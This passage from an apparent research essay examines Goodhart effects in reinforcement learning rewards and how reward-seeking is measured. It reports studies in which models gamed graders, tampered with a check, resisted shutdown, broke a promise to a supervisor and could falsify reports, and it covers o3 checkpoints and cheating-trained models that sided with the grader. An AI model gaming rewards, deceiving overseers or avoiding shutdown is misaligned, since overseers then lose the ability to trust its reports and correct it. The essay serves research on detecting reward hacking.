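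Exact rewards can also give the wrong impression of what failure looks like. A blank image is obviously a failure, but the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger medical verifier produced long, thorough answers. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

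The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. A policy can meet those criteria by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and the rubric barely covers errors or digressions. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. No people checked the overall preference either, so some of the preference for the untrained model could come from the judges' bias toward shorter answers.

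Choosing the last good checkpoint by eye, as Black and colleagues did with their images, would be unreliable for answers like these. But training on exact rewards has also produced subtle damage, such as an octopus with extra arms and explanations padded with irrelevant features. The rubric failure resembles the file-size experiments in that both rewards omitted part of the goal, so applying them more accurately could not fix the problem.

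### More data, hidden preferences and the size of an effect

More preference data can make a learned reward more accurate, but it doesn't narrow the gap between a byte count and the intended goal. Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical example with noisy labels. Annotators compare every pair in a set of responses, and the policy picks the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. As the set grows, the expected difference between the chosen response's true reward and the best available true reward approaches zero. An experiment on file size cannot show this improvement, so it may make learned rewards look less promising than they are.

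More data and better judges remove only the errors in predicting a judgement, not flaws in the judgement itself. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the stronger verifier reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. An exact but incomplete reward can imitate the loss that remained, but an experimenter needs a learned reward, or a deliberately flawed copy of the true one, to reproduce the loss that the stronger verifier removed.

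A learned judge may also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with the task. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies judges with a hidden trait, such as a preference for one of two animals, whose scores serve as the reward in unrelated tasks involving numbers or syllables. In two settings with a Llama model, sloths and lemurs, the policy shifted toward the judge's preference in all eight pairs of runs under one version of the reward. But with a Qwen model, elephants and tigers, the policy shifted away from the judge's preference, and the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the wording of the question. A file-size experiment cannot show this kind of failure, because a program that counts bytes has no preference between animals to pass on.

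The size of an effect is the result least likely to carry over. In the access-rule study, the same flaw did much more damage in one implementation than in another by the same team. Some effects are more stable. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. But all three models came from the same family and used the same training program, and each configuration had only one training seed. If a reward for short answers halves accuracy in an experiment, the drop in accuracy is more likely to carry over to learned preference rewards than its exact size.

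### Which testbeds can produce which kinds of Goodhart effect

The four kinds of Goodhart effect can help an experimenter choose a testbed, since some testbeds cannot produce the kind they want to study. In the table, "flawed copy" means a version of a known true reward that the experimenter has deliberately damaged.

| Kind | File size or length | Flawed copy | Learned preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
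| Regressional | Yes, if outputs with the same score differ in quality | Yes, with noise of a known size | Yes, and more comparisons reduce it |
| Extremal | Yes, and the extremes are predictable | Yes, if the flaw matters most at high scores | Yes, and the model's own accuracy may also change |
| Causal | Yes, for example when padding adds length | Yes, if the copy rewards something that only accompanies quality | Yes, but the experimenter has to find the feature responsible |
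| Adversarial | Only through tampering with the program or its inputs | Only if the experimenter leaves an opening | Yes, including by misleading the judge |

In the regressional case, the distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs. File size at a fixed resolution is bounded, so it cannot have such a tail. To study heavy-tailed errors with best-of-n sampling, an experimenter could start with an exact reward and add a fixed random error to each output's score, drawn from a power law.

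*Embedded Agency* relates extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation. A word count is exact at any length, so it involves no extrapolation. In an experiment on length, only the relation between length and quality changes when the answers become extreme. With a reward model, the relation between its score and the preferences it is supposed to predict may also change. An experiment with an exact reward therefore isolates one of the two causes, which helps explain the decline but likely underestimates it.

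Causal effects are harder to recognize. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. They expected a plot of the true reward to look much the same as in the regressional case. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can pad some answers without adding information and score them again. If the proxy rises and the true reward does not, the proxy has a causal flaw. This test is informative for a reward model but not for a word count, which always rises with padding.

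Adversarial effects require a policy that acts on some representation of how its outputs are scored. An image model trained on file size does not appear to need such a representation, because it can score well by denoising toward a plain background. The language models in *Countdown-Code* come closer because they tampered with a check, but they did so in a setting built for that purpose. Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable of adversarial strategies, and a smooth curve from an exact reward does not rule this out.

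### How a habit of gaming rewards spreads

Experiments that train on a single objective measure damage on that task, but they usually don't test whether a policy that learns to exploit one reward becomes more likely to exploit others. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) tested this using more than a thousand demonstrations of gaming the stated measure of success on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. Models trained on these demonstrations also gamed rewards in new settings, and GPT-4.1 showed unrelated misbehaviour, such as trying to avoid shutdown. Because the models copied demonstrations instead of discovering exploits through reinforcement learning, the experiment shows that a habit of gaming rewards can generalize, but not how often an ordinary reward would create that habit.

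*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more general habit called reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help its users behaves the same way whenever the grader also rewards helping them.

Their method separates the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and reports, which describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and developers who prefer single ones. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks:

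gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when the developers prefer them)

The logit of a rate p is log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everybody else shared it.

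To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the developers. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed only for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and this version had learned its role least well.

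They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later checkpoints. Its choices between users, developers and European law, measured for comparison, changed much less.

Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, even though using the tool was the way to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

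| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read the documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The increase was less clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the researchers do not know why.

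Learning to exploit rewards seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points, about a quarter of the increase in gpt-oss-120b.

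The rise seen in o3 during ordinary training may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after its reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a small replication done during a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or variety.

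*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking (reasoning about reward) over behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the toy model, more diverse training favours reward-seeking, and enough diversity can make it dominate even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models.

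Training in varied environments could favour a general habit over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which starts with ten times the weight of a general habit of looking for whatever the grader rewards. Each training batch multiplies the weight of every strategy that worked in it by 1.1. After 100 batches in one environment, the trick still has ten times the weight of the habit. If the 100 batches are instead split equally among ten environments, each trick grows only during its own ten batches, while the habit grows during all 100 and ends up with about 530 times the weight of any one trick.

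An experiment with a single programmatic objective corresponds to the case with one environment, where the specific trick keeps its advantage. If a model trained only to write short answers shows no sign of considering its grader, that result is weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of tasks. Programmatic rewards could still help test the theory. An experimenter could train policies on one, five or 25 exact metrics, each described in the prompt and open to gaming, while keeping the total number of rollouts the same, and then check whether the policies game a new metric that appears only in the evaluation. This design could also show whether the habit appears gradually or only above a certain level of variety.

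### Testing whether a finding carries over

Before applying a result to learned rewards, an experimenter should write down the prediction, its supposed cause, and what would count as a failure. For example, several studies found that a reward for brevity made models give up on hard mathematics problems. The supposed cause is that GRPO's normalization cancels the small weight on brevity when every answer is wrong. If so, any easy reward, not only one for brevity, will have the same effect unless the policy earns it only for correct answers. The prediction could count as having failed if correctness stays within two points of a control run in most of five seeds. Because effect sizes transfer poorly, the prediction should concern the direction of the change or the order of several methods.

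The next step is to repeat the experiment with a second exact reward that works the same way but has different content. In this example, the policy could earn a small reward for using few commas. The comma reward has to vary when all the answers are wrong and be easy for the model to earn. If correctness does not collapse, the original finding may have been about length, perhaps because short answers leave no room for working. This run needs no judge, so it makes sense to do it before any expensive experiment.

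A learned reward, such as a model that scores politeness, is worth using only after that. The starting model, prompts, training method and number of rollouts should stay the same, so that any new result comes from the reward. Only correctness still has an exact score in this example, and the policy may learn phrases that the reward model rates as polite but people would not.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to check this. Every 20 steps, the policy answers a set of questions from outside the training distribution. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade each answer. The experimenter records the stronger judge's score, the difference between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects. The reward on the training tasks is also worth recording, since a remedy may look safe only because it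 slowed training.

People should compare a random sample of the same answers, with some from before training and some from the end. With 400 comparisons, a preference rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect only a large effect. If correctness collapses when the reward is for brevity or commas but not when it is for politeness, the experimenter should check how much the politeness scores vary on the hard problems before rejecting the explanation. For example, a reward model that gives every wrong answer a low politeness score would already be acting as a conditioned reward.
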